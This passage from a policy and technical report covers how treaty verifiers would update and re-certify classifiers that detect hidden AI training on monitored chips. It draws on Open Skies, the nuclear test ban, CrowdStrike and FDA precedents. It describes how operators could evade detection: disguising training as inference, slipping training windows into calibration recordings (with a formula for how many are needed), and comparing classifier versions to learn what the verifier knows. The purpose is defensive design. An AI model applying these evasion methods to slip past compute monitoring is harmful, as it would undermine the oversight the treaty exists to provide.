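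1. The old version stays in use, with a gap that both governments know about.
2. The Director-General looks for an emergency measure and finds none that helps. A lower compute threshold wouldn't expose hidden training, and a smaller cluster size would only put more chips under the same faulty classifier.
3. The United States raises a formal concern. China has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to respond. If the response is unsatisfactory, the United States can turn to the Executive Council, where nothing passes without China's agreement.
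4. The technical body concludes that its methods no longer provide sufficient assurance. Under the draft, operators must then power off the affected chips.

The outcome depends on whether China can veto this last conclusion as well. If the conclusion counts as a "decision" of the technical body, China can veto it, and both countries keep running their chips under a classifier that misses most of the evasion. If it is only a finding, China's veto of the update leads to a shutdown, which would probably include American chips, since the evasion would work on them too. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from the institute where the draft originated, doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It says that chips must be shut down when they can't be verified, but also that members can veto the technical body's decisions.

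One milder response is for the technical body to order slower links between chips, though a member could veto that too. Another is for inspectors to re-run more of the declared work while the dispute lasts. The draft already gives them continuous access to declared datacentres, and Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for technical methods. The remaining options are drastic. A party can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters. Force, the draft's last resort, is meant for use against a state trying to build superintelligence, and a veto is weak evidence that a state is doing so.

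Adding verification methods to the emergency list would be a small change with a large benefit. Thirty days may be too short for a new compute threshold to achieve much, but it is long enough to run a new classifier on years of stored recordings. If the classifier found a hidden training run, the evidence would remain after the emergency measure expired.

### Who gains from each default

A treaty can specify what happens while the parties disagree about an update. Whoever benefits from that default has less reason to compromise.

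| While the dispute lasts | Who benefits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The old version stays | The objector, especially one that uses the evasion | The dispute never ends |
| The new version applies provisionally | The side that wanted the update | A faulty version casts suspicion on honest operators |
| The chips stop | The side that loses less from a shutdown | A party starts a dispute in order to halt a rival's AI work |

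Keeping the old version while an objection is resolved rewards delay. During a 90-day dispute, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could reach the draft's training limit up to 31 times.

Provisional application burdens operators. If the new version raised the false-alarm rate by two percentage points, 10,000 chips doing permitted work would produce 576,000 more flagged windows a day.

A shutdown puts pressure on both sides to settle, but it puts more on the side with more chips. A country with five times as many chips as the other loses five times as much computing each day, so the smaller power could use the threat of a shutdown to win concessions on other matters. This default suits Scher and colleagues' priorities, because they consider the premature creation of superintelligence far worse than a loss of AI services. Governments that doubt this would be unlikely to accept the default.

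The best default is probably to apply a new version provisionally, with limited effect. Once it had passed the agreed tests, the verifier would run it beside the old version, whose alarms would keep their full effect. An alarm from the new version would only entitle the verifier to question the operator and re-run the declared work, and chips would have to stop only if the operator refused. Honest operators would face extra questions but no formal accusation, and cheats couldn't count on continuing to exploit gaps in the old version.

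Parties may not follow a written default. Under Open Skies, if the parties can't agree within three weeks on a state's quota of observation flights, the previous year's quota continues. Yet in 2018 regular flights stopped after Georgia refused any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory, according to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin. The parties didn't agree until 22 October, and normal flights were expected to resume the next year, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (2019). For a classifier, the parties could build the default into the monitoring equipment, which would load any version digitally signed by the technical body unless both governments stopped it.

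### The dispute over Russia's Tu-214ON

A party may object to new monitoring equipment for reasons that have little to do with the equipment. In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 states examined the Tu-214ON, a new Russian observation aircraft, over ten days at an airfield near Moscow. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, every head of delegation except the American signed the document approving it.

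One state's refusal was enough to keep the aircraft from being used for observation flights. The certification rules, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, prohibit those flights until all participating states agree on a report. States that don't take part can't reject the report.

*U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that the United States at first gave no reason for refusing the aircraft, which carried a digital camera that had received approval in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. A week after the refusal, a senior State Department official told a Senate committee that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts". The next day the United States told the other parties that it would approve the aircraft. It signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing, and TASS reported that all three types of Russian observation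 aircraft now had permits.

Russia accused the United States of putting politics before the treaty. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) noted that members of Congress had been taking a harder line on the treaty, partly because Russia restricted American flights. Politics seems the more likely reason for the refusal, since the American delegation had as much time as the others and could have stated any technical doubts on the spot. The public record doesn't prove this, and a technical reason is still possible. Certification covers the aircraft and its sensors together and sets the minimum height for using a camera, so a familiar camera has to be examined again on a new aircraft.

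The delay did little harm, because Russia had other aircraft and the quota dispute had already stopped regular flights. A 13-day delay would be serious for a classifier with a known gap, because the 10,000 chips could reach the training limit more than four times in that period.

A treaty could make such refusals harder by requiring an objector to give technical reasons within, say, five days, and treating silence as approval. A government could still invent a reason, but the other side's experts could test it. The treaty could also allow objections only on the grounds that the technical body didn't follow the test procedure or that the change goes beyond what the parties delegated.

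### A classifier for each side

The nuclear test ban treaty leaves each member state to decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that the treaty's data centre in Vienna collects readings from more than 300 stations and sends them to member states in raw and analysed form. The treaty isn't yet in force, but a preparatory commission of 187 signatories oversees the provisional operation of the stations and the data centre (CTBTO, 2025).

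The data centre also does some screening for all states. It marks events that look natural or non-nuclear and scores how well each event meets the criteria. Any state can ask it to apply that state's own criteria as well, or to install software that the state supplies. Neither request needs other states' approval.

For AI chips, this would mean governments receive the same telemetry and analyse it with whatever classifier they like. The draft by Scher and colleagues already allows this, since it has the United States and China run independent verification efforts using all the technical body's monitoring data.

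If each government had its own classifier, it could retrain the classifier and use it the same day. It could also keep the program secret, so that operators would have no copy to test disguises against. An evader would have to fool programs it had never seen, possibly several of them. If two classifiers each had a 60% chance of detecting a disguise and their errors were independent, the chance that both missed it would be 16%. In practice the chance would be higher, because both sides would know many of the same evasions and their classifiers' errors would overlap.

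The drawback is that a government accused on the basis of a secret program's alarm can deny the accusation, and the accuser then has to reveal its method or leave other countries unconvinced. Something similar happened in 2019, when the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a complete halt in nuclear testing. Russia denied it, and the agency didn't publish data that would have let others check. Private classifiers would also have no performance standard, so a government could set its threshold low enough to find something suspicious whenever it wanted.

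An inspection could settle the matter, but it would need approval. Once the test ban treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Under the draft AI agreement, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

At declared datacentres, however, inspectors are already on site. Each party could have a yearly quota of checks that need no justification, for example 500 re-runs of declared work. A government could use 400 of these on jobs that its own secret classifier flagged and 100 on jobs chosen at random, which would make it harder for the operator to work out what had caused suspicion. The other party would not have to accept the classifier's flags, because the evidence would come from the re-runs.

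Secrets are also harder to protect when monitoring chips than when monitoring earthquakes, because a seismic recording reveals little about a country's industry. Sending detailed chip readings to a foreign classifier could expose the operator's secrets. The classifier could instead be installed where the readings are kept, as with the software that states can install in Vienna, but the host might copy it. A reasonable compromise would be to share only the slow chip readings and keep the fast current recordings in the operator's country, where a jointly approved classifier would analyze them.

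Smaller countries would need help to analyse the data. The CTBTO runs a programme called National Data Centres for All, which aims to enable every signatory to access and analyse the monitoring data (CTBTO, 2026). Without a similar programme, most members of an AI treaty would have to trust American or Chinese analysis.

The test ban combines shared and national screening, and an AI treaty probably should too. Alarms with legal consequences need to come from a classifier that both sides have examined. Private classifiers are better suited to helping each side decide where to look.

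### What an update gives away

An operator can compare two versions of a shared classifier to find out what the verifier has learned. Suppose the operator has five secret ways to disguise training, and all of them score below 0.2 on the old version. On the new version, the third scores 0.95 and the others haven't changed. The operator can conclude that the verifier has discovered the third disguise and probably not the other four. If the operator receives the new version for review 30 days before installation, it has 30 days to switch to another of the disguises. Attackers similarly compare ordinary software before and after a security update to locate the flaw that the update fixed.

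An update can also reveal an evasion to a government that hadn't thought of it. If the update adds a handwritten rule to detect short dips in the current, the evasion is fairly obvious. The 400 trees of a refitted random forest are harder to interpret, but reviewers need recordings of the evasion to check that the new version detects it. The draft agreement would require the technical body to give those recordings to both the United States and China.

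The danger is greatest for informants. If only ten engineers knew about the third disguise, an update that detects it gives their employer a short list of suspects. Releasing several changes together on a fixed schedule would give informants some protection by hiding when the verifier learned of an evasion. But the operator could still find out which evasions the verifier knows about by testing each disguise separately.

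A government with a private classifier can limit the damage by searching its stored readings for the new evasion and requesting checks at suspicious sites before it reports the evasion to the technical body for the shared classifier. Other countries would remain exposed to it in the meantime, and the government might be tempted never to report it.

Disclosure has one advantage for the verifier. An operator that learns the new version can detect its disguised training has to stop training or switch to a method that may be slower or easier to detect. The violation may then end without an accusation, and the recordings of it remain in the archive.

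## How is a classifier re-certified after a change?

Re-certification consists of the tests and approvals that a changed classifier must pass before its results count under the treaty. The tests have to cover much more than the evasion that prompted the change, because refitting a classifier can alter its results for any workload. Two existing systems show how to approve changes without starting again each time. The United States lets makers of medical software get planned changes approved in advance, and certifiers of secure computer products sort changes into minor and major ones. A treaty could use both methods, but each new version would also need to be tested on known training runs after it is installed, because a classifier that has stopped detecting violations raises no alarms, just like one that has no violations to detect.

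### What an update can break

Engineers use the word regression for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Overall accuracy can rise in spite of regressions, because it depends only on the difference between two counts:

change in correct results = cases fixed − cases broken.

Fibresolve, a program that examines chest scans for signs of a lung disease, provides an example. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version on the same 300 patients. They reported that the old version was correct for 222 patients and the new one for 228, and that the two disagreed on ten. The program gives a yes-or-no answer, so exactly one version is wrong whenever they disagree. The update therefore corrected eight errors and introduced two.

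Two regressions in 300 cases is a good result for a medical program. At that rate, an updated workload classifier would mislabel 192,000 windows that the old version had labelled correctly, out of the 28.8 million that 10,000 chips produce in a day. These errors would do limited harm if they were scattered over many workloads, since an alarm needs several flagged windows close together, but far more if they all came from one customer's workload or one known evasion.

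An update can cause regressions, in which the classifier misses evasions it used to catch. A neural network trained further on only new examples often loses accuracy on earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining from scratch on all the recordings collected so far mostly avoids this, but some regressions can remain. Researchers have found them even between two versions of a model that differ only in their random starting points. The certifier therefore has to retest every known evasion, including those unrelated to the update.

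### Two classifiers, one set of recordings

An update can also make a classifier worse at recognizing permitted work. In Kimpson's tests, retraining on evasions led one of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to flag all prefill as training. Kimpson had rebuilt both versions of the classifier from the published recordings and instructions. The table compares the share of windows that each version flagged as training.

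| What the chip was doing | Fitted to honest recordings | Also fitted to evasions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode (generating an answer) | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill (reading a prompt) | 2.4% | 100% |
| Decode and prefill together | 0.4% | 16.7% |
| Training hidden beside inference, target share 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Training hidden beside inference, target share 50% | 0% | 100% |
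| Training hidden beside inference, target share 75% | 100% | 100% |

Although the first classifier's average detection rate was 67%, it completely missed one hidden run. That was the only hidden run in which neither the training nor the inference paused to keep to its share of the chip.

Kimpson had set a simple entry test for the comparison. A classifier had to flag at least 80% of the ordinary training and at most 20% of the permitted inference. Both passed, even though the retrained version flagged every window of prefill. It passed because the recordings contained 850 windows of decode and only 170 of prefill:

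170 / (850 + 170) = 16.7%.

If the test had contained equal amounts of each, the rate would have been 50% and the retrained version would have failed. Whether it passed depended on how much of each kind of work the tester recorded. An operator whose customers submit long documents and want short answers runs a lot of prefill, so the classifier would have flagged it almost constantly despite having passed its test. A performance standard should therefore set a false-alarm limit for each kind of permitted work, in addition to the limit for each country.

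The comparison doesn't show that retraining on evasions usually has this effect. Kimpson's reconstruction was only 91% accurate even on the original recordings, while Gargiulo and Kulp reported 97%. Because results can depend so much on the setup, the certifier should test each version on recordings from several sources.

### Old thresholds and new scores

After each refit, Gargiulo and Kulp recalculated the threshold in their rule for short dips in the current, because an old threshold may not suit a refitted classifier. The threshold was 0.40 for the version fitted to honest recordings, 0.32 for the version retrained with one strategy left out, and 0.47 for the version retrained with some model families left out. If the random forest labeled a recording as inference and the recording contained a dip of 0.36 with the right frequencies, the rule would change the label to training in the second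 version but not in the other two.

Recalculating the threshold can produce odd results too. Kimpson also built a classifier from labelled examples and set its threshold so that about 95% of permitted windows would score no higher. But 98.8% of those windows scored exactly zero, so the threshold was zero. The classifier then flagged any AI workload for which a single one of its 500 decision trees voted "training". It worked well on most of Kimpson's recordings, but a small change in permitted work could have caused many false alarms.

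A threshold also depends on the recordings used to set it. When Kimpson resampled the two runs that had set the threshold for the detector fitted only to declared work, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. A certifier should treat the threshold as part of the version, record how engineers chose it, and repeat the calculation after every refit.

### Recordings from an operator who cheats

An operator can corrupt an update by slipping some training into the recordings of its permitted work. How much it needs depends on how the engineers set the threshold. If they choose it so that a share α of n recorded windows will score above it, the operator must add about

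k = n × α / (1 − α)

windows of training. Beyond that point, the highest-scoring share α consists entirely of training, so the threshold rises to the level of the training scores.

For the 340 honest windows and α = 5% in Kimpson's experiment, the formula gives 18 windows, which is the number that hid the best-disguised run. Hiding it took 38 windows with α = 10% and four, or 20 seconds, with α = 1%. A stricter limit on false alarms therefore makes this kind of tampering easier. The verifier could set a separate threshold from each of several recording sessions and use the lowest, so that one corrupted session couldn't raise the threshold. That would cause some extra false alarms, and nobody has tested it on workload classifiers.

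Mixing training workloads into the examples used to fit Kimpson's detector had a less uniform effect. A small amount hid full fine-tuning but left low-rank adaptation fully detectable. Hiding the best-disguised run took 1,000 windows, or 60% of the total, which supervising inspectors would surely notice. A certifier who tested the detector only on low-rank adaptation would have missed the smaller corruption, so the check should include several kinds of training.

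Certifiers could also use a defence that researchers proposed for spam filters in 2008. For each operator, they would train the new version with and without that operator's latest recordings, and reject the recordings if they made detection worse. This only reveals damage that affects the test results. If an operator corrupted the data to protect an evasion that nobody else knew about, both versions would score equally well. Supervised recording is therefore the main protection, and the comparison is a second check that takes little extra work.

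### CrowdStrike's fast track

A mistake by the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 shows the risk of skipping full testing when a change seems too small to need it. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (CrowdStrike, 2024) describes two ways the company updates it. New versions of the program go through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files of detection rules, meant for quick responses to new attacks, skipped these stages and went to customers after an automatic check.

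CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused computers to crash:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The developers' 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the last value. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value.
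3. The company released four rules of this type in March and April. All had the same wildcard and worked normally.
4. On 19 July it released two more, one of which needed the 21st value. The automatic checker assumed that the program supplied 21 values and approved the file.
5. The program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of Windows computers, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an insurer's estimate that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers first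 and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

The four earlier releases gave the company false confidence because none of them had used the faulty part. The automatic checker also missed the fault, because it used the same wrong definition as the rules it was checking. A treaty's technical body could make a similar mistake if it tested a new classifier only in its own laboratory, with software that assumes nine signals when some sites supply eight. It should therefore do part of the certification on the monitoring equipment that will run the new version.

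An outside certificate didn't prevent the failure either. Each new version of the Falcon program passed Microsoft's certification tests with the rule files current at the time, but later files reached customers without going through those tests. CrowdStrike describes such files as configuration data, not code. A refitted classifier could avoid re-certification through the same distinction, because the program that reads the trees may stay the same while every tree changes. A treaty should require the fitted parameters to be certified together with the program.

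Afterwards CrowdStrike added checks on the number of inputs, wildcard-free tests of every field, and a staged release for rule files. It also hired two outside firms to review its work, and it let customers decide when to install new rules. Under a treaty, giving customers that choice would have the same drawback as letting governments opt out of updates.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that learns from data. The maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2023, some makers of AI devices have avoided repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, and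 the current edition, FDA's 2025 guidance of the same title, keeps them:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release it. It also sets the criteria for passing.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and what happens when several changes combine.

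The maker can then carry out a listed change without asking again, provided it follows the protocol. If the new version fails the agreed criteria and the maker can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and keep the change off the market.

Under the protocol, the maker compares each new version with both the original and the one before it. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. Suppose a workload classifier starts with a detection rate of 95%, and each version may be up to two percentage points worse than the one before. After five updates, the rate could have fallen to 85% without a failed test. If no version may be more than two points below the original, the rate can't fall below 93%.

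The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes such a plan doesn't cover. In one, a maker of skin-examination software may add new smartphones if their cameras meet a specification in the plan, but it must apply again to add a heat-sensitive camera. In another, a maker retrains a program that warns of a patient's sudden decline and finds that it can now predict the decline in advance. The plan didn't cover prediction, so the maker must apply again before advertising it. A third maker must apply again because it changes how it decides the right answer for each patient, though it otherwise follows its plan.

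The same limits would suit a treaty. A plan could cover new chips whose readings meet a specification, and leave decisions about new types of sensor to governments. If a refitted classifier turned out to recognise the large-scale generation of training data, the verifier couldn't start using it for that purpose on its own authority. Engineers who had agreed to label recordings under supervision couldn't start relying on the operator's labels instead.

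Fibresolve's maker used a plan for the update described earlier, which added a second model and the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the new version to meet the standard set for the original. It also had to be less than 10 percentage points worse than the old version, after allowing for chance, at both detecting the disease and clearing patients who didn't have it. The new version did slightly better at both. The researchers, some of whom work for the company, kept the old version for the 29 patients whose lung capacity was missing. A verifier could similarly keep an old classifier for chips that don't report a newly added signal.

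A treaty would need a much tighter margin. If the share of permitted work that the classifier clears fell by almost 10 points, a false-alarm rate of 3% would rise to nearly 13%. On 10,000 chips, that would add about 2.9 million flagged windows a day. Inspectors couldn't follow up that many flags, whereas a doctor can weigh a wrong result from Fibresolve against other evidence about the patient.

Few makers have used these plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers who did the count couldn't identify what kept other makers from using them. Use seems to be growing in radiology, where *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

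The public summaries of those 34 plans don't mention continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may cover both, but users can't check. Rival governments would want to see the monitoring plan and the retraining threshold before they agreed to let a technical body act alone.

The European Union has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems. Under its AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't say how precise the definition must be. Defining changes in advance would be the hardest part of a plan for a workload classifier, because nobody can describe an evasion before it has been found. The plan would instead have to specify how engineers record a new evasion, which signals they may use, and which tests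 the new version must pass.

### Minor and major changes

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. It deals with changes after they are made. A licensed laboratory examines one version of a product, and a national body certifies only that version. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, but China isn't one of them.

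Since most products change soon after certification, the countries use a procedure called assurance continuity. The developer writes an impact analysis that lists every change, identifies the earlier evidence each change affects, and concludes whether its effect on security is minor or major. The certification body then decides whether it agrees. If the changes are minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate without another laboratory evaluation. If they are major, a laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse results that the changes didn't affect. Several minor changes can together count as a major one.

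This procedure can handle changes that nobody planned, which an FDA-style plan can't. But it depends on tracing which parts of a program a change affects, which is a weakness for a workload classifier. Engineers can often do that for ordinary software, but refitting a random forest may change all of its trees. Every refit would then count as major, even if it altered almost none of the classifier's results. CrowdStrike had the opposite problem, since anyone who judged its faulty file by size would have considered it a minor change.

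A certifier could avoid both mistakes by running the old and new versions on the same large collection of recordings and counting the labels that differ, separately for each evasion and each kind of permitted work. The change would count as major if the labels differed for more than an agreed share of the recordings in any group. Engineers can run this comparison in hours because it uses stored recordings.

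When the certification body reviews a minor change under assurance continuity, it doesn't check whether the product can resist attacks discovered since the original evaluation. Some countries, including Germany, offer a separate reassessment for this purpose, even if the product hasn't changed. A treaty would need the same, because a classifier can become less reliable even if no one modifies it. The technical body could repeat the full tests every year on recent chips, software and evasions, and withdraw a version that no longer met the standard.

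### Five changes to a classifier

Neither system was designed for workload classifiers. The next table shows how each would probably treat five common changes.

| Change | Under a plan approved in advance | Under an impact analysis |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold within the agreed band | Covered | Minor |
| Retraining on one new evasion | Covered if the plan sets out how to record and label it | Major, since any result may change |
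| New features from the same signals | Covered if the plan describes that kind of feature | Major |
| New chip type | Covered if the chip's readings meet the plan's specification | Major for the new chip; results for older chips may stand |
| New sensor | Not covered | Major |

The two systems differ most over retraining and new features, the changes that repaired the classifiers in the 2026 experiments. A treaty that treated both as major would have to commission a full evaluation for every new evasion. The better arrangement is to approve a plan for the first four changes and use impact analysis for anything the plan doesn't foresee. The technical body could then match the tests to the change:

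| Change | Tests to repeat | Witnesses | Staged release | When to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Detection and false-alarm rates for every group, from stored scores | Technical body; either government may repeat the calculation | All sites at once | Any group goes outside its limits |
| Retraining on one evasion | All known evasions, all permitted work, a held-out strategy test, comparison with the original and latest versions | Technical body and experts from both governments | A random 1% of chips, then 10%, then all, beside the old version | It misses planted training that the old version detects, or exceeds a false-alarm limit |
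| New features | The same tests as for retraining, plus attacks by a red team that knows the features | Technical body, experts from both governments and the red team | Stored recordings first, then the same stages as for retraining | The same conditions as for retraining, or a site can't supply the data |
| New chip type | Permitted work, ordinary training and disguised training on the new chip; a shorter check on older chips | Inspectors present while the operator runs the work | New chips only, with extra re-runs of declared work | The readings fall outside the specification; use re-runs alone |
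| New sensor | All tests, plus accuracy, resistance to tampering, and what the sensor reveals about the operator's models | Both governments and the operator's security staff | One site in each country, with the old sensors still running | It fails, someone can forge its readings, or it reveals more than agreed |

Governments could witness some of these tests without travelling. If the recordings, program and random seed are fixed, each government can refit the classifier on its own computers and compare a digest of the result with the digest of the version it is asked to accept. A match shows that nobody has secretly altered the fitted classifier, but the recordings themselves may not be genuine, so someone still has to be present when an operator makes them. The number of recordings each test needs and how often certifiers can reuse them depend on the error rates in the standard.

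New chips need a rule for the period before re-certification is complete, because operators will want to use them on the day they arrive. The old classifier might miss training on the new chips or flag everything, and if the verifier exempted them, an operator could move hidden training to them. For a few weeks, extra re-runs of declared work are a reasonable substitute for the classifier, and they give the operator a reason to help with the recordings. An operator who sent the verifier some chips before installing the rest could avoid most of the delay.

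### Releasing a version that can fail silently

CrowdStrike's faulty file made computers crash within minutes, so a staged release would have exposed it quickly. A staged release would also expose extra false alarms in a classifier, because operators would soon report them. But a fall in detection causes no crashes or complaints, so a staged release alone wouldn't reveal it.

The verifier therefore has to plant some training jobs at every stage. Inspectors could run short jobs on a few monitored chips without telling the classifier's operators when, using both the newly discovered disguise and older ones. Playing a stored recording into the program would be simpler, but it wouldn't test the sensor or the connection to it. The new version should move to the next stage only after it has detected the planted jobs at the required rate.

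A staged release could also help an operator hide a prohibited training run if the operator knows which chips have the new version. The verifier should therefore choose the chips at random and keep the choice secret. On a site with 10,000 chips, the first stage would cover 100. If an operator were training on 1,000 chips, the chance that the first stage would include none of them would be below 1 in 30,000. Even a small first stage could catch a large hidden run, if the classifier works on single chips.

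Rolling back is harder for a verifier than for most software companies. CrowdStrike could return to its earlier rules because they were safe, but a verifier that returns to an old classifier reopens the gap the update was meant to close. By then, the operator may have learned about the gap from the update. Inspectors should therefore re-run more of the declared work during a rollback. If the failed version's only fault is too many false alarms, they should also keep running it in the background, since its flags can still help them choose what to re-run.

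An operator might deliberately cause a rollback by running unusual but permitted workloads until the new version exceeded its false-alarm limit, then demanding the old one back. To prevent this, the limit should apply only to kinds of work that the operator declared before the release, and inspectors should re-run a sample of the flagged jobs to confirm that they were permitted. A sudden increase in unusual workloads just after an update would also be a good reason to question the operator.

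## How much testing does each new version need?

With about 1,240 independent test runs, certifiers can check that a new classifier's detection rate for training is at most one percentage point lower than the old one's, if they test both versions on the same recordings. At the average length of Rahman and Tajdari's runs, these would take only about 100 GPU-hours. The runs also need to be varied, because many recordings of one disguise mostly repeat the same information, and variety is much harder to obtain than computing time. Test results also become less trustworthy as engineers learn from them, and tests on known evasions can't show how well a version would detect a new kind.

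### What a clean test proves

Suppose a classifier misses a share p of disguised training runs. The chance that it detects all of n independent runs is

(1 − p)^n.

A classifier that misses 1% of runs has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 of them, so a perfect score on 100 runs is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. To find out what a perfect score does prove, certifiers can look for the highest miss rate that would still produce one 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

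p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

The bound depends heavily on what counts as one trial. The contest between classifier and evader produced 421 disguised runs, but these used only 51 variants from 20 strategy families. If a new version detected all 421 runs, the bounds would be as follows.

| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | Upper bound on the miss rate |
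|---|---|---|
| A run | 421 | 0.7% |
| A variant | 51 | 5.7% |
| A strategy family | 20 | 14% |

The bound of 0.7% applies to further runs of the same variants on similar chips. A government that wants to know what share of new evasion families might escape detection has to use 14%, and even that assumes future families are a random draw from the same pool as the 20 tested. To lower the bound to 5%, a red team would have to invent 59 families and the classifier would have to detect every one; a bound of 1% would require 299 families, again all detected.

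The 14% is also a best case, because it requires a perfect score on families that the classifier hasn't seen. In the held-out strategy tests, detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. If those five count as failures, the measured failure rate is 25%, and the 95% upper bound is about 46%.

### Why windows aren't independent trials

Rahman and Tajdari cut each usable run into about 19 windows on average. If the disguised runs matched that average, they produced about 8,000 windows. Treating these windows as independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.04% from the same data, nearly twenty times lower than the bound for runs.

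Windows from one run share a chip, a model, a program and a disguise. In this dataset, neighbouring windows also share half their readings. If the classifier misses one window, it will probably miss the next. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that such data are worth is

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of windows, m is the number per run, and ρ is the correlation between results within a run. If ρ is 1, the 8,000 windows are worth 421 trials, one per run. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 800. Certifiers would have to measure ρ for each kind of work, since a disguise that varies over time probably gives less similar windows than one that runs steadily.

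Language-model tests have the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which measures how far an average score is likely to be from its true value, was about three times as large as it would have been if the questions were independent. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the test measured the average score about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would have.

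Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software for language models reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, the tester needs four times as many cases to achieve the claimed precision. The paper's method estimates the error by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. A certifier could likewise resample whole runs, or whole strategy families if the aim is to predict performance on new families.

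As a separate precaution, Rahman and Tajdari used all the windows from a run either for fitting or for testing, so they never tested a classifier on a run they had used to fit it. This grouping prevents inflated scores, but windows from the same run still aren't independent trials.

Recording the same disguise again helps only a little. Miller works through a similar case, in which a tester asks a language model each question several times and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. A red team with time for another hundred recordings should therefore record mostly new variants.

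### Comparing two versions on the same runs

An update should fix a gap without making the classifier worse at anything else. Certifiers can check this by testing the old and new versions on the same runs, so that only the runs the two versions classify differently affect the comparison. If they tested each version on a different set of runs, part of the difference in results would come from one set being harder.

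Let b be the number of runs that only the old version detects (the regressions), and c the number that only the new version detects. The estimated loss is (b − c)/n. If the versions are equally good and disagree on a share ψ of runs, the standard error of this estimate is about √(ψ/n). The number of runs needed is then

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ψ / δ²,

where δ is the largest loss the certifiers will tolerate. The value of z₁ depends on how often they are willing to approve a version that is worse by exactly δ, and z₂ on how often they want an equally good version to pass. For a 5% chance of wrong approval, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, z₂ is 0.842.

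With a tolerated loss of one percentage point and 2% disagreement, this gives

n = 2.487² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,240 runs.

If the two versions are tested on separate runs and each detects about 98% of training, the 0.02 in the formula becomes 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392, and each version needs about 2,400 runs. The certifiers would have to record about 4,800 runs in total instead of 1,240.

Of the 1,240 shared runs, the versions would disagree on about 25. The new version passes if

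b − c + 1.645 × √(b + c) < 12.4,

where 12.4 is 1% of the runs. With 14 regressions and 11 fixes, the left-hand side is 11.2 and the version passes. With 15 and 10, it is 13.2 and the version fails. A single run can therefore decide the result, so both governments should agree on the rule and the list of runs before anyone sees a score.

The advantage of pairing depends on how similar the versions are. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range within which disagreement should normally lie. For two versions that each detect 98%, the range is zero to 3.9%, with the upper end reached when their errors are unrelated. The next table shows the rounded number of shared runs needed.

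| Disagreement | Tolerated loss of 1 point | Tolerated loss of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620 | 2,500 |
| 2% | 1,240 | 4,900 |
| 3.9% | 2,400 | 9,700 |

At 3.9%, each version needs as many runs as it would in separate tests, but the certifiers still need fewer recordings because both versions use the same ones. Most updates should need fewer runs, since the new version is fitted to nearly the same data as the old. Language-model testers have also found large savings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than usual by pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers.

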